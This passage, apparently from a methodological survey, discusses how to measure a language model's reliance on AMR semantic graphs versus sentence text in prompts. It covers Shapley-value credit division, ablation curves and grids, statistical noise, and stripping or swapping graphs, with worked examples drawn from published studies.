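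Whether the graphs appear to help can depend on the metric. On SNLI, another inference dataset, the graphs raised Phi-3's macro-F1 from 27 to 39 when the prompt had no worked examples. Raut and colleagues count this as an improvement, but accuracy fell from 77 to 67 per cent. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, and a value of 27 is hard to reconcile with 77 per cent accuracy on three labels that are about equally common. The scoring program may have treated outputs outside the three labels as extra labels, in which case the gain mostly reflects tidier formatting.

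### Dividing the credit on HANS

Removal loss gives each representation credit only for what the other can't replace, so two fully redundant representations get none. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging over the order in which the inputs arrive. *Prompt Valuation Based on Shapley Values* (2023) applies it to prompts, with the task score as the quantity to divide. For two representations, the text's share is the average of its gain when it comes first and its gain when it comes second:

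$$\phi_T=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(T)-S(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(T,G)-S(G)\big]$$

The graph's share has the same form with T and G exchanged. The interaction term measures how much the two achieve together beyond the sum of what each achieves alone, which is the definition in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (2020):

$$I=S(T,G)-S(T)-S(G)+S(\varnothing)$$

Min and colleagues didn't test the prompt with both representations removed, so the HANS calculation needs a substitute for that score. The natural choice is 0.50, the score expected from guessing.

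| | Text | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Gain when added first | 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
| Gain when added second (removal loss) | 0.87 − 0.70 = 0.17 | 0.87 − 0.82 = 0.05 |
| Shapley share | 0.245 | 0.125 |

The Shapley shares add up to 0.37, the whole gain from 0.50 to 0.87. The text looks more than three times as important as the graph by removal loss, but only about twice as important by Shapley share. The interaction is 0.87 − 0.82 − 0.70 + 0.50 = −0.15.

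A negative interaction is a sign of redundancy. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) treats the interaction as synergy minus redundancy, and each Shapley share as an input's unique contribution plus half of what the two inputs share. If there is no synergy on HANS, only the text supplies 0.17, only the graph supplies 0.05, and either could supply the remaining 0.15.

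The −0.15 on HANS is only the net effect of redundancy and synergy, so the redundancy could be 0.20 and the synergy 0.05. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) makes the same point about a related measure, which can be zero when redundancy and synergy are both present and cancel out. A small part of the −0.15 is also unavoidable, because without any interaction GPT-4o would have needed an accuracy of 1.02, which is above the maximum of 1.

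There is some evidence that interaction terms detect redundancy. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) trained a text classifier on data with invented words, two of which were interchangeable signals for the same category. A pairwise Shapley interaction index recovered this redundancy with a macro-F1 of 0.90. However, two interchangeable words are a much cleaner case of redundancy than a sentence and its graph.

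The Shapley share also has a drawback, because half of it is measured on a prompt that nobody intends to use. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) warns that the share can understate how much the actual prompt depends on a word, and reports the effect of each part alone and the effect of leaving it out alongside the Shapley value. With two representations, the same four runs give all three figures, so there is no reason to report only one.

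### Measuring the fourth prompt

The figure of 0.50 for HANS is plausible because, with both representations removed, every prompt is identical, and a model that always gives the same reply would get exactly half of a balanced set right. But GPT-4o might instead have asked for the missing sentences. If the scorer marked those replies wrong, S(∅) would be zero and the interaction would be −0.65. The interaction and the size of each Shapley share depend on S(∅), but the difference between the two shares doesn't, since it always equals S(T) − S(G).

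On MNLI, the choice of baseline can determine whether the graph gets positive or negative credit. Min and colleagues list chance as 0.33 because MNLI has three labels. But their prompt allows only "Yes" and "No", and "No" is correct for two of the three labels. A model that always answered "No" would score about 0.67, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.68 from graphs alone.

| Assumed MNLI score with neither | Text's Shapley share | Graph's Shapley share | Interaction |
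|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.325 | 0.095 | −0.51 |
| 0.67 | 0.155 | −0.075 | −0.17 |

A real study should therefore run the fourth prompt instead of assuming its score. In a task like this one, where nothing else in the prompt varies, only a few dozen repeats would be enough to show the model's default answer.

The negative interaction on MNLI also isn't good evidence of redundancy, because it results largely from interference, with the graph lowering the score when the text is present. A negative interaction suggests redundancy only if neither representation lowers the score.

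### Counting changed answers

Removing the graph on MNLI raises GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.16, so the graph's removal loss is −0.16. A negative loss makes sense as a measure of usefulness, because GPT-4o does better without the graph, but not as a measure of reliance. Adding the graphs increased the number of "No" answers by 2,274, so at least that many of the roughly 10,000 answers must have changed. By the definition of reliance as changed answers, GPT-4o relied on the graph a good deal, even though the graph made it less accurate.

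*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) makes a similar argument about models that take an image and a caption. If a model gets an item wrong both with and without the image, accuracy does not change, although the model may have used the image and misread it. Accuracy can also hide reliance when the model answers correctly. A model that correctly reports a mismatch between a picture of a dog and a caption about a cat will probably still report a mismatch when the picture is removed. The same thing can happen in inference tasks, where a model may correctly answer "No" when given both representations but also answer "No" by default when given neither.

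To solve this, they compute Shapley values from the model's output, such as the probability of a match, regardless of whether the answer is correct. They also ignore the sign of each contribution, so an input that pushes the model the wrong way still counts. An experimenter with access to answer probabilities could do the same for text and graph, using the probability of whichever answer the model gives when it has both.

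Without probabilities, counting changed answers is the practical alternative. For each pair of prompts, the report should include:

- answers that went from wrong to right, and from right to wrong
- answers that went from one wrong answer to another
- refusals and replies in the wrong format
- the overall score, with a paired test of the difference.

Some answers will change between two runs of the same prompt, so the experimenter needs to know how many. If 12 per cent of answers differ between the text-only prompt and the prompt with both text and graph, and 5 per cent differ between two runs of the text-only prompt, then the change of prompt accounts for roughly 7 points. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) use a more careful version of this correction in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They ran each question 20 times without added context and 20 times with it, calculated how much the accuracy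 on each question changed, and subtracted the change that random sampling alone would produce.

Zhang and colleagues added about 10,000 tokens of made-up words, which can't help with any question. GPT-5.4's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, fell by only 2.1 points. After the correction, its accuracy on individual questions had changed by an average of 4.6 points, up or down, and on the worst-affected tenth of questions it fell by 26 points. An AMR graph is far shorter than 10,000 tokens, and they found that the effect tends to grow with length. Still, if nonsense can change answers, adding a graph may change some answers for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

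## Removing a growing share of the text or the graph

Deleting a whole representation gives two scores, one with it and one without it. Deleting it gradually gives the scores in between, and plotting them all against the share removed produces an ablation curve. The curve can distinguish a model that stays accurate despite small gaps from one that loses accuracy with the first missing word. It can be hard to interpret, though, because removing ten per cent of a sentence is very different from removing ten per cent of a graph, and because the intact representation can make up for gaps in the other.

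### The two published curves

Jin and colleagues started from the complete AMRCoT prompt, randomly deleted a share of the tokens from either the text or the graph, and scored GPT-4's answers. They repeated this with different shares. Their released script takes one column to cut, text or graph, and one ratio, such as 0.5, so each run leaves the other representation whole.

They ran this on the 131 sentences that have both gold graphs and named-entity labels, and on 1,000 random WMT16 sentences with parsed graphs. On the entity task, F1 fell steeply as they cut the text and only marginally as they cut the graph. They describe the translation results as similar. The plots have no printed values, so only the directions are certain. The horizontal axes also differ, with the entity plot showing the share removed and the translation plot showing the share kept.

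The graph curve on the entity task is nearly flat, as expected, because the complete gold graph had added only 0.03 points. If deleting the whole graph lowered the score by more than that, the cause must be the AMRCoT wording with its empty slot, or chance. Deleting only part of the graph can lower the score further, because a model may misread what is left. Half a graph can therefore be worse than either a whole graph or none.

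The text curve is steep partly because the text contains wording that the graph lacks, and partial removal is more likely to break up longer phrases. If each word has a 50% chance of being kept, all three words of "well over 9%" remain one time in eight, while a one-word name remains half the time.

Nobody seems to have repeated these measurements on a newer model. Nguyen and colleagues worked with more recent models in 2026, but their task experiments compare the whole graph with no graph. The closest recent evidence comes from experiments that removed only text.

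### Why equal percentages are not equal cuts

The graph for "The relationship between Obama and Netanyahu is not exactly friendly" looks like this without its position numbers:

```
(f / friendly-01
   :ARG1 (r / relation-03
      :ARG0 (p / person
         :name (n / name :op1 "Obama"))
      :ARG2 (p2 / person
         :name (n2 / name :op1 "Netanyahu")))
   :mod (e / exact)
   :polarity -)
```

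The sentence has 10 words, so "Netanyahu" is 10 per cent of it. The graph has 33 pieces if a program splits it at the spaces, and more if it also splits off the brackets. The branch that represents Netanyahu has 10 of the 33 pieces, or 30 per cent. Removing him from both therefore takes three times as large a percentage from the graph as from the sentence.

A random cut can also reverse the meaning of this example without leaving a visible gap, and it is more likely to do so in the sentence than in the graph. Cutting 10 per cent of the sentence removes one word, and one time in ten that word is "not". This leaves "The relationship between Obama and Netanyahu is exactly friendly", a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Cutting 10 per cent of the graph removes about three pieces. The negation takes up two, the role ":polarity" and its minus sign, and a random cut removes both only about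 0.6 per cent of the time. About 17 per cent of the time it removes just one, leaving a stray minus sign or a role with no value, and a reader can see from either that something is missing.

If "not" is deleted from the text but the graph is left intact, the two also contradict each other. A wrong answer may then come from the model following the text instead of the graph, so for that sentence the deletion tests which one the model follows when they conflict.

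Removing part of a graph can also break its notation. If the cut removes one of the two brackets after "Obama", every concept is still there, but the graph, read strictly, now attaches Netanyahu to Obama instead of to the relationship. Everything after that moves too, so the minus sign negates "relation" instead of "friendly". A language model may not read brackets that strictly, and the indentation may help it, but the experimenter can't tell whether an error came from lost content or from broken notation.

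Removing a variable can do similar damage. In the graph for "the boy wants to go", the boy's variable appears twice. If the first occurrence, which introduces the boy, is removed, the second refers to nothing.

The effect of deleting a single token also varies widely. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that removes one token at a time from causal reasoning questions and runs the model 100 times for each removal. Removing some tokens, including ones a person wouldn't need, lowered accuracy from 100 per cent to zero. On a question that the model usually got wrong, many removals raised accuracy to nearly 100 per cent. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) compares gradual deletion with edits to a single important word, and concludes that models have more trouble with short edits that change the meaning than with complete rewriting.

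The task matters as well. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted every noun from two inference datasets, MNLI and the adversarial dataset ANLI, and measured how much of the model's advantage over chance was left. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 90 to 60 per cent where chance is 33 keeps 27 of its 57 points above chance, or 47 per cent.

| Model | Advantage left on MNLI | Advantage left on ANLI |
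|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Open-weight models | 47–70% | 14–29% |

Deleting words by the same rule hurt performance much more on ANLI than on MNLI. Perhaps the remaining words in MNLI more often make it possible to guess the answer, or perhaps the models had seen more of MNLI in training. Either way, a steeper curve on one dataset than on another doesn't show that the model relies more on text in the first.

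Shuffling the words left the open-weight models with only 32 to 52 per cent of their advantage on MNLI, a lower range than after removing every noun, even though shuffling deletes nothing. The share of tokens removed is therefore a poor measure of damage. This is probably even more true for PENMAN notation, where the order of the brackets determines who does what.

### Choosing what to cut

The experimenter can avoid some of these problems by cutting larger or more meaningful units than tokens.

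| Unit | Effect on the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | may remove "not", a slash or a bracket | mixes lost content with broken notation |
| Truncation | keeps the start of the text or graph | the result depends on what comes first |
| One node or edge | can remove the negation and nothing else | may disconnect everything below it |
| Subtree | removes the whole branch for Netanyahu | the cuts differ greatly in size |

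Truncation is simple and easy to reproduce, but the content appears in a different order in the text and the graph. The first 60 per cent of the example sentence is "The relationship between Obama and Netanyahu". The first 60 per cent of the graph contains "friendly", the relation and Obama, but neither Netanyahu's name nor the negation. A model that combined the two fragments would wrongly interpret the relationship as friendly, even though each cut only removed information.

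For the graph, it is better to delete whole nodes and edges. A program can turn the graph into triples, delete some, and write out the rest with matching brackets. The example has 16 triples, counted the way Smatch counts them. Deleting the one for the negation leaves a valid graph. Deleting the edge from "relation" to Netanyahu's node leaves that node unattached, so the experimenter has to either delete the node and the branch below it or attach the node somewhere else. If another edge leads to the same node, as in the example of the boy who wants to go, the program can introduce the node there without losing anything else.

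Deleting a subtree removes roughly the equivalent of a phrase and leaves a valid graph. But a subtree near the top can contain nearly the whole graph, so a fair comparison requires limiting subtree size or recording how many triples each deletion removes.

The fact is probably the best unit to remove when comparing text with graph. The experimenter lists the facts that matter for the answer, such as Netanyahu's involvement or the negation, and removes each from the text, the graph or both. For example, the experimenter can replace Netanyahu's name with "someone" in the sentence and delete the name from the graph while keeping the person node. Both versions are then well formed and lack the same information. The position numbers in Jin and colleagues' graphs are useful for this, as long as they stay out of the prompt.

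The last step of an ablation curve differs from the others, however small the units removed, because it leaves an empty slot in the prompt. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) treats deleting 10 per cent of a component's words and deleting the whole component as separate kinds of change. A report of an ablation curve should likewise mark its endpoint separately.

### How redundancy flattens both curves

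Even perfectly matched cuts will miss redundancy if the experimenter makes them in one representation at a time. Suppose each answer depends on one fact, which appears once in the text and once in the graph. A random cut removes it from the text with probability p and from the graph with probability q. The model has accuracy a if at least one copy survives and accuracy b if neither does. If the two cuts are independent, both copies are gone with probability pq, so

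$$\text{accuracy} = b + (a-b)(1-pq)$$

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the formula gives:

| | Graph whole | Half of graph removed | Graph gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text whole** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Half of text removed** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| **Text gone** | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The top row and the left column give the two curves that a one-at-a-time ablation would produce, and both are flat at 0.90. Cutting half of both representations lowers the score by 10 points, and cutting half of one after deleting the other lowers it by 20. An experimenter who saw only the flat curves might conclude that the model needs neither representation, so the two have to be cut together, in a grid.

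Jin and colleagues' text curve wasn't flat, so the text and graph weren't fully redundant on their tasks. Suppose the text is always enough when it contains the fact, but GPT-4 can get only a quarter of the facts from an intact graph. With the same a and b, deleting all the text lowers accuracy from 0.90 to 0.60, while deleting the whole graph doesn't lower it. This matches the published pattern of a steep text curve and a flat graph curve, even though GPT-4 can answer some questions from the graph in this example. The flat curve therefore shows only that the text is enough when it is present.

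The corners of the grid are the four prompts from complete removal. If each answer needs just one fact, the formula predicts the middle of the grid from the corners. When answers need several facts, the middle also shows whether the model can combine facts from two damaged sources. Suppose two models have identical scores in all four corners, each answer needs three facts, and the experimenter deletes half of each representation at random. The first model can take one fact from the text and another from the graph, so it has all three with probability (1 − 0.25)³, or 0.42, and its accuracy is 0.67. The second model needs all three facts from the same representation, so it has them with probability 1 − (1 − 0.125)², or 0.23, and its accuracy is 0.59.

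A sharper comparison keeps the amount of deletion constant. It again uses answers that need one fact, and deletes half the facts from each representation in one of two ways. In the overlapping version, the text and graph lose the same facts, and accuracy should be 0.70. In the complementary version, each keeps the facts the other loses, and accuracy should stay at 0.90. The text is equally damaged in both versions, and so is the graph, so differences in length or broken wording can't explain the 20-point gap. A model that ignored the graph would score the same on both.

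Real results will deviate from these predictions because the formula is simple. It has no term for interference from the graph. F1 and BLEU are also not averages of right and wrong answers, so the formula can predict only the pattern of those scores, not their exact values. A grid that fits the formula would show that either copy can supply the answer, but several mechanisms inside the language model could produce it.

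### A graph supplied twice

Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran a small version of such a grid in *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*. They studied G-Retriever, a system that answers questions about graphs (not AMR graphs). It gives a language model the same graph twice, once as text and once as a single vector that a small neural network computes from the graph. The system's developers had taken their own ablations as evidence that the text and the vector complement each other.

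Di Francesco and colleagues replaced each graph's vector with the average vector from the training data to remove the information specific to that graph. They did this both with the written graph in the prompt and with it deleted. The Llama-2-7B scores below are accuracy on ExplaGraphs and SceneGraphs, and the share of top answers that were correct on WebQSP.

| Benchmark | Both intact | Vector averaged | Written graph deleted | Both changes |
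|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExplaGraphs | 85.6 | 85.4 | 66.4 | 65.5 |
| SceneGraphs | 81.4 | 81.0 | 30.2 | 30.7 |
| WebQSP | 70.3 | 68.5 | 41.3 | 42.4 |

The model wasn't getting answers from whatever the vector contained about individual graphs. Averaging the vector lowered the score by less than two points when the written graph was present. The last column shows that averaging still made almost no difference when the written graph was removed and the model had no other source for the graph's content. The small drop in the first case is therefore unlikely to be explained by the model using the written graph as a substitute for the vector.

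The effect of removing the vector depended heavily on the method. Replacing it with zeros instead of the average lowered scores by 60 to 82 points. The model had learned to work with a vector in that position, but it could be the same vector every time, and a learned vector with no connection to any graph did as well as the original. A researcher who tested only zeros would have wrongly concluded that the model relied heavily on the graph. Leaving the AMR slot in a prompt empty is less drastic, but a drop in scores could likewise come from either the missing content or the unfamiliar gap.

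### Grids for classifying papers and web pages

The most extensive published grids come from node classification, in which a model labels an item in a network, such as a paper in a citation network. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Prompts*, Finkelshtein, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model, mainly OpenAI's o4-mini, with the text of the target item and of each neighbour up to two links away, along with the neighbour's label where known.

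They then deleted a random share of the links, shortened every item's text to a fixed percentage of its tokens, and measured accuracy for each combination, averaging five runs with a planned 1,000 test items each. The table also includes their separate scores for prompts with no neighbours and with all neighbours.

| Dataset | Items | Links that join items with the same label | No neighbours | All neighbours | Which cut hurts more in the grid |
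|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cora | papers | 83% | 64.2 | 83.4 | links |
| arxiv | papers | 66% | 68.1 | 74.3 | links |
| cornell | web pages | 12% | 81.6 | 84.2 | text |

Finkelshtein and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model can infer from the links. In cora, linked papers usually have the same topic, so the model can infer a paper's label from its neighbours. In cornell, linked pages usually have different labels, and each page has a long text of its own. The same model can therefore appear to rely on the graph or on the text, depending on the dataset.

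It is less clear how much accuracy drops when links are removed. Finkelshtein and colleagues write that accuracy "collapses" without links when the text is intact. But a prompt with every link deleted should be nearly identical to their prompt with no neighbours, which scored between 64 and 82, a loss of 19 points on cora, 6 on arxiv and less than 3 on cornell. The cornell results also come from far fewer items than planned, because the dataset has 191 pages and each run could use only the fifth set aside for testing, or about 38.

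A more serious problem for interpreting the grid is that deleting a link also removes the linked neighbour's text and label, because neighbours appear in the prompt only through their links. The cora paper "A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Job-Shop Scheduling" has six neighbours, five of them with known labels, and four of those labels are "Reinforcement Learning". Deleting its links would remove six titles and five labels from the prompt. The model could have got the answer by counting labels, without using the structure of the network.

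Finkelshtein and colleagues partly separated these effects by also having the model write short programs to search a table of all the items. Deleting links from this table leaves every item's text and every known label available. They report that accuracy stayed high on all three datasets even with no links, as long as the text was intact. This suggests that much of the accuracy lost with the ordinary prompt came from losing the neighbours' text and labels.

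They also shuffled the links at random, which keeps the number of neighbours but gives each paper the wrong ones. This shows how strongly neighbours can mislead the model, which deletion alone would not show. On Cora, accuracy with neighbours up to two links away fell to 44.5, about 20 points lower than with no neighbours in the prompt.

On photo, a dataset of shop products with long descriptions, cutting text sometimes improved the results. The full prompts often exceeded the model's limit on input length, and shortening the descriptions let the prompts fit. AMR prompts for single sentences won't reach such limits, but graphs for whole documents might. Results could then improve as more of the text or graph is removed because the prompt fits, not because of what the removed part meant.

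An AMR grid avoids the main problem because the text and the graph have separate slots, so cutting one doesn't change the other. A smaller version of the problem remains within the graph, where cutting one part can also remove another. For example, if cutting the edge to Netanyahu's node removes the whole branch, his name is lost too, and a drop in score may be due to the missing name rather than the missing relation.

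### How many sentences and how many cuts

A curve or grid is useful only if its differences are larger than the noise. For items that are either right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy x measured on n items is

$$\sqrt{\frac{x(1-x)}{n}}$$

At 60 per cent accuracy, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points for 131 items and 1.5 for 1,000. The standard error of F1 has a different formula, but these figures roughly indicate the precision of Jin and colleagues' two experiments.

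Differences between points on a curve can be more precise, because every point uses the same sentences. If gains and losses are about equal, the standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of the number of items whose result changed, divided by n. If a cut changes a tenth of the results, the standard error is about 2.8 points with 131 items and 1 point with 1,000. Even with a paired test, a difference of less than about 5 points on the 131 sentences could easily be chance. That probably includes the marginal fall Jin and colleagues saw when they cut the graph.

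Rerunning the same experiment also changes the score. Di Francesco and colleagues tested one trained system twice on WebQSP without changing anything, and the scores differed by 1.04 points. They therefore counted a difference only if it exceeded 2 points and passed an exact McNemar test. The 1.84-point drop with their averaged vector on WebQSP did not meet this standard.

Getting similar scores on reruns doesn't make a result reliable. For most of their prompts without worked examples, Raut and colleagues used five random seeds and got similar scores each time, so their confidence intervals were narrow. Those intervals account for the model's randomness but not for how much the score would change with different test sentences. For prompts with worked examples, they used five different sets of examples, which is more informative because the choice of examples can greatly affect the score.

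Random cuts add another source of noise, since one cut may remove "not" and the next may remove "The". The remedy is to make several cuts to each sentence and average the results. This helps less than it might seem to. If σ² is the variance between sentences, τ² the variance between cuts of the same sentence, and m the number of cuts per sentence, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{nm}$$

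Only the second term shrinks with more cuts. At 60 per cent accuracy, σ² and τ² add up to 0.24. If three quarters of that variance is between sentences, making ten cuts instead of one to each of the 131 sentences lowers the standard error from 4.3 points to 3.8. Counting ten cuts of one sentence as ten separate sentences in a significance test will produce false positives.

Making more cuts helps more when comparing points on a curve, because most of the variation between sentences then cancels out. Nesting the cuts reduces the noise further. The experimenter puts the facts or tokens of each sentence in a random order once, then removes the first 25 per cent, the first 50 per cent, and so on. Each larger cut then includes the smaller ones, so the curve doesn't jump because a word removed in the 25 per cent cut was kept in the 50 per cent cut. The text and the graph need separate random orders,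 or the two cuts won't be independent and the formula with pq won't apply.

A grid with three levels for each representation (whole, half and gone) has nine cells, five of which involve random cuts and need repeats. With 1,000 sentences and five cuts per sentence in those cells, the grid takes 29,000 model calls. Comparing only overlapping with complementary cuts takes 10,000, so it's a good place to start if the number of calls is limited. In either case, the experimenter should decide in advance which cells to compare. A finer grid has dozens of possible comparisons, and at the usual threshold about one in twenty will look significant even if the cuts make no difference.

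## Stripping, swapping or contradicting the graph instead of deleting it

Deleting the graph from a prompt removes the concepts it names, the relations between them, and several lines of brackets and colons, which might affect the answers regardless of their meaning. If the score changes, deletion can't show which of the three caused the change.

One way to separate them is to put something else in the graph's place. For "Obama receives Netanyahu", the options look like this:

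| In the graph's place | Concepts | Relations | AMR notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: nothing | none | none | none |
| Stripping: a shuffled list of the graph's concepts | right | none | none |
| Swapping: the graph of another sentence | wrong | wrong | yes |
| Contradicting: the same graph with ARG0 and ARG1 exchanged | right | reversed | yes |

A shuffled list of concepts would be the same for "Obama receives Netanyahu" and "Netanyahu receives Obama". So if a model does as well with the list as with the graph, it isn't getting who received whom from the graph.

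### Keeping the concepts and removing the relations

Nguyen and colleagues stripped graphs to investigate why AMR had not helped their models. They wanted to know whether a graph gives a model any information about relations that it couldn't get from the sentence.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 went through 300 sentences from PAWS and discarded the ones that were too simple to be worth describing, which left 178. It then turned each remaining sentence's parsed graph into a few plain English statements. For example, the description of a sentence about the 1975–76 NBA season includes the statement "It was the 30th season of the league."

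The test measures how well a model predicts this description from the prompt. The measure is perplexity. For a description with N tokens r₁ to r_N, it is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(r_i\mid \text{prompt},\, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the graph supplies relations the model missed, adding it to the sentence should lower the perplexity.

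The graph could also lower it for other reasons, so there was a third prompt with the sentence and a list of the graph's node labels. These are the results for the two models without any further training:

| Model | Sentence only | Sentence and graph | Sentence and node labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.42 | 3.64 | 3.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.11 | 14.91 | 14.34 |

The graph lowers perplexity by about a fifth in both models, as the first two columns show, but most of that improvement can't come from the relations. In the third column, the labels alone achieve 90 per cent of the reduction for Llama and a larger reduction than the whole graph for Qwen. The fine-tuned versions of both models showed the same pattern.

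Perplexity is an average per token, so even Llama's remaining gap of 0.08 adds up over a whole description. Going from 3.72 to 3.64 makes a 20-token description about 1.5 times as likely. By the same calculation, adding the node labels to the sentence had already made it about 30 times as likely. For Qwen, going from the labels to the full graph makes the description about half as likely. The results change in opposite directions for the two models, and there are no figures for the variation between sentences, so this is weak evidence that the relations have any effect.

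The test may also miss some of their effect because it averages over every token. In one example from the instructions to Claude, "John gave a book. The recipient of the book was Mary," only the two names depend much on who did what, so the other tokens dilute any benefit. Scoring only the names would make the test more sensitive.

### What the node labels give away

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the graph lowers perplexity because models associate formal structures with short factual statements. This explanation fits the third column poorly, because the node labels there are in an ordinary comma-separated list under the heading "Supplement".

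Vocabulary seems a more likely explanation for the improvement. The NBA sentence never uses the word "league", but both the list and the description do. Another sentence says that "Captain" was hulked in 1739 and broken up in 1762, and its list includes "ship", which the parser had to infer. Swapping in the labels from a different sentence would show how much of the improvement comes from having any list at all.

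The list also retains some information about relations, because the labels stay in the order of the graph. In the "Captain" example, 1739 comes shortly after the label for hulking and 1762 comes after the one for breaking up, so a reader can match each event to its date. This might make the relations look less important than they are. Shuffling the labels would fix this.

Another flaw favours the graph. Claude wrote the descriptions from the parsed graphs, so they presumably repeat some of the parser's mistakes, which a model can predict from the graph but not from the sentence alone. Even with this advantage, the graph barely beat the list in one model and lost to it in the other.

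### Entities, predicates and subgraphs

In an older experiment, Yao, Guzhva and Barbosa (*Semantic Graphs for Syntactic Simplification*, 2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B rewrite complicated sentences as several simple ones. They adapted the AMRCoT prompt, then replaced the full graph with subgraphs (one for each event or statement), a list of only its entities, or a list of only its predicates.

The table has their results for 1,104 very long sentences from Orlando, a corpus on the history of women's writing. "Meaning" is BERTScore recall, an automatic estimate of how much of the original meaning survives. "Length" is the average number of words in a main clause plus its subordinate clauses, so a lower number means simpler sentences.

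| Added to the sentence | GPT-3.5 meaning | GPT-3.5 length | Llama meaning | Llama length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 12.65 | 0.74 | 7.89 |
| Full graph | 0.81 | 12.79 | 0.78 | 11.74 |
| Subgraphs | 0.80 | 11.65 | 0.78 | 12.45 |
| Entities only | 0.79 | 10.99 | 0.70 | 7.75 |
| Predicates only | 0.73 | 7.34 | 0.70 | 7.55 |

Yao and colleagues present this task as a counterexample to Jin and colleagues' finding that AMR mostly doesn't help. Llama preserved more meaning with the full graph, but its clauses also became about 50% longer. Copying the original sentence would earn a perfect meaning score of 1.00, so a model can raise its score by simplifying less. On WebSplit, a second dataset with shorter sentences, the full graph slightly lowered both models' meaning scores and lengthened their clauses.

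The lists did worse than the full graph, which seems to conflict with the perplexity test. But each list leaves out half the concepts as well as all the relations. A model given a list of predicates might treat it as what to cover, and drop some names and dates. Testing the effect of the relations alone would require a list with both entities and predicates, which Yao and colleagues didn't try.

### Networks without their links

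Xu, You and Ma (2025) ran a similar comparison on larger networks in *When Structure Doesn't Help*. They used Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, to label items such as papers and web pages. One template arranged an item's neighbours in a tree and encoded each one's position. A second gave a random sample of neighbours in no particular order, and a third gave only the item itself.

| Dataset | Structured template | Unordered neighbours | Item only |
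|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88.1 | 88.6 | 85.4 |
| Citeseer | 80.3 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| Pubmed | 92.6 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| School | 66.4 | 82.0 | 91.1 |
| Roman Empire | 48.6 | 59.7 | 62.2 |
| Amazon Ratings | 41.0 | 41.7 | 40.4 |
| Average | 69.5 | 74.5 | 75.3 |

The structured template has the lowest average entirely because of School and Roman Empire, where neighbours usually have different labels. On the other four datasets, the three templates average between 74.6 and 76.3. The unordered neighbours also do slightly better on average at predicting missing links, with 83.9 against 81.8.

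These results agree with the perplexity test, but they are only loosely relevant to AMR. A paper's own text often reveals its topic, so the links may add little. In a sentence graph, the links show who did what, and two sentences with opposite meanings can have the same nodes. Vicuna was also tuned for this kind of input, whereas most AMR experiments use a model not specially trained on the graphs.

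### Giving the model another example's graph

Stripping tests whether the relations add anything once the model has the concepts. The experimenter can also swap in a graph from another example to test whether it matters that the graph belongs to the sentence. The model still gets a complete, well-formed graph, and the rest of the prompt stays the same.

Nobody seems to have published such a test with written AMR graphs. The closest test is by Di Francesco and colleagues, who studied G-Retriever, which gives a language model each graph twice, as text and as a learned vector. Besides averaging the vectors, they swapped them in two ways. In one test, they gave the model the vector from a different example. In the other, they recomputed the vector from a different example's graph but left the question and the written graph unchanged. They did not retrain the model for either test.

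The table shows the change in score, in points, after each swap.

| Benchmark | Another example's vector | Vector from another graph |
|---|---|---|
| ExplaGraphs | −1.3 | −1.1 |
| SceneGraphs | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| WebQSP | −0.9 | −0.6 |

None of the swaps had an effect larger than the study's two-point threshold, which agrees with the result of averaging the vectors. Deleting the written graph lowered the scores far more, so the answers do depend on it. The size of that drop is harder to interpret because the system always had a written graph during training, so deleting it also gives the model an unfamiliar kind of input. Di Francesco and colleagues therefore use the deletion results mainly to compare systems.

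A swap can also leave the input almost unchanged, as it did with G-Retriever, whose vectors for different graphs had an average cosine similarity above 0.99. The model may have been able to use a more informative vector.

So the researchers trained a new version whose vectors did differ. In this version, the vector depends on both the graph and the question, which makes the choice of swap important. These are the results for SceneGraphs, with the written graph in the prompt:

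| Version of the system | Another example's vector | Vector from another graph |
|---|---|---|
| Full new version | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Trained without the content of the graph's nodes | −9.6 | +0.4 |
| Trained without the question in the vector | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The second row shows how a careless swap can wrongly suggest that a model relies strongly on the graph. Using another example's vector lowered the score by almost ten points, but the score stayed the same when the vector kept the right question and only the graph changed. The model had been relying on what the vector contained about the question or the likely answer.

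The system in the third row does use the graph, although its swap result alone suggests otherwise. When the researchers deleted the written graph and repeated the swap, the score fell by 3.3 points. With the written graph in the prompt, the model could do without the vector's information, so the swap alone didn't reveal that the model used the vector. The same redundancy flattens an ablation curve, and the solution in both cases is to change both copies.

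The score can also be too coarse to show an effect. On WebQSP, swapping the graphs in the new version lowered the score by 1.97 points, just under the two-point threshold. The swap also made the correct answers less likely, by enough to pass the study's threshold for likelihood. Experimenters with access to a model's probabilities should also record them in a swap test.

The design of the test transfers to AMR prompts, but the numbers don't. G-Retriever's vector has no words in it, and the model can interpret it only because the system was trained to produce it. A written AMR graph contains ordinary names and English verbs, which any language model has seen before.

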